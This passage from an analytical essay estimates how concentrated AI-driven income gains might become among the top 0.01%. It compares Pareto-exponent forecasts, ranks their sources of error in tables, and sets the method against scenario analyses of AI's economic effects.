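The generalised Pareto distribution moves the forecast the other way. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) shows that the strict and generalised versions give different top shares for the same α. With an α of 1.4, the form of the generalised version in which many people receive almost nothing gives the top 0.01% a 10% share.

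Most of that last difference disappears if the forecaster knows the top 1% share. The top 1% get 37% of the gains under the generalised version, but in both versions the top 0.01% get 27% of what the top 1% receive.

### Starting from the top 1%

This suggests a better way to make the forecast. If S is the share of the top 1% and only gains within that group follow a Pareto tail, then

share of the top 0.01% = S × 0.01^(1 − 1/α)

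With S known to be 27%, an error in α has half as much effect on the log of the forecast, and the 95% range based on 400 observations narrows from 4–15% to 5–10%.

S is hard to find because the exponent doesn't determine it. Wildauer and Heck take the amount held below the threshold directly from survey data and use a fitted curve only for the tail. That works for existing wealth, but no survey yet records AI gains separately, so a forecaster could use a proxy. The richest 1% of American households own 37% of wealth in the Survey of Consumer Finances and 54% of listed shares. With α = 1.4, the top 0.01% would receive 10% of the gains if they were distributed like wealth and 14% if they were distributed like listed shares.

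S can be very uncertain even for existing wealth. *How Wealthy Are the Rich?* (Schulz and Milaković, 2021) combines a German survey with a rich list and finds that tiny differences in how often the rich decline to answer change the estimate of tail wealth by an order of magnitude.

### Which errors are largest

The next table applies the original formula to errors of plausible size. The distribution row uses the lognormal and generalised Pareto results above.

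| Source of error | Example | Forecasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Median α for labour income (3.35) or capital income (1.46) | 0.16% or 5.5% | 35 |
| Drift | α for American capital income in 1970 (2.0) or after 1985 (1.2) | 1% or 21.5% | 22 |
| Distribution | Lognormal or generalised Pareto | 2.2% or 10% | 4.5 |
| Threshold | Two thresholds on the 2003 list of rich Americans (α of 1.3 or 1.09) | 12% or 47% | 3.9 |
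| Sampling | 95% range with 400 observations | 4% to 15% | 3.7 |

The order of the last three depends on the example, and with only 34 observations, sampling error would rank first. The gap between the first two and the rest looks more reliable.

Ownership comes first because it determines which data are relevant. If AI mostly raised the pay of skilled workers, the forecaster should use an exponent for labour income, and the top 0.01% would get very little. If the gains went to shareholders, the forecast would be dozens of times higher. The exponents for labour and capital income aren't interchangeable. De Vries and Toda rejected the hypothesis that they were equal in 86% of samples, and capital income had the lower exponent every time. Across countries, the two exponents were almost uncorrelated.

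Changes in the exponent cause larger errors in longer-range forecasts. The 22-fold change is an extreme case, but the change in the inverse exponent that Gabaix and colleagues report for American incomes between 1973 and 2012 would still raise the forecast about 12-fold. Over the shorter period from 2017 to 2025, α among billionaires with up to $50 billion fell from 1.44 to 1.25, which would raise the forecast from 6% to 16%.

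*Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* estimates the exponents from tax records with standard errors of only about 0.001, so sampling error changes this forecast by less than half a percent of its value. But the exponent for total income keeps falling as the threshold rises from $200,000 to $2 million. The paper suggests this is because total income mixes labour and capital income, which have different exponents. The estimates for capital income alone are roughly constant above $500,000.

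If the forecaster knows that the gains will go to owners of capital, and the other four errors are independent, we can roughly estimate their joint effect by combining their ratios on a log scale. The highest plausible forecast is then about 50 times the lowest. Eliminating sampling error would narrow that range only to about 40-fold. So collecting more data on today's fortunes would improve the forecast less than learning who will own the AI systems and whether the exponent is changing.

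### Comparison with scenario analysis

Scenario analysis starts from assumptions about growth, jobs and the division of income instead of fitting a tail. Dynan and colleagues use four scenarios to study how AI might affect the American federal budget over 30 years. For each scenario, they specify who receives the extra income but don't break down the top fifth of the population any further, so the last column below is an addition to their work. It is based on the assumptions that the extra income within the top fifth follows a Pareto distribution with de Vries and Toda's median exponents, and that a third of it goes to capital in the second and third scenarios.

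| Scenario | Extra output after 30 years | Who receives the extra income | Share of it going to the top 0.01% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to their income without AI | The same as their share of income without AI |
| 2. Inequality rises | 16% | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth | About 3% |
| 3. Some people lose their jobs | 16% | The same as in scenario 2 | About 3% |
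| 4. Capital wins | 35% | Capital owners in the top fifth | About 9% |

In the fourth scenario, 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently, and the capital and labour shares of income nearly swap places.

Dynan and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, which they think would be exceedingly difficult. A forecast from an exponent looks more rigorous because it comes with a 95% range, but that range usually covers only sampling error, the smallest source of uncertainty in the ranking above. To give a realistic range, a forecaster would need to assign probabilities to different owners and different future exponents, which is as hard as assigning them to the scenarios.

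Scenarios have a similar weakness, since the distribution of the gains is an assumption. Dynan and colleagues also leave out some possibilities, including one in which AI helps lower earners most and inequality falls. But their assumptions are easy to see and change. The fourth scenario has faster growth than the second and adds large job losses. It also changes who gets paid, which is the largest source of error in the exponent forecast.

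Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, instead use a model to derive GDP, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income from paths for AI capabilities up to 2030. Their "modest" path adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. But even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities might not settle the economic questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress.

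The two methods work better together. A scenario can supply the size of the gains and the kind of income they arrive as, and the exponent can then be used to estimate how they are divided among the people at the top. In the fourth scenario, the extra income is 26% of all output after 30 years. The top 0.01% would get 11% of that extra income (about 3% of all output) if α is 1.4, and 28% (about 7% of all output) if α is 1.2.
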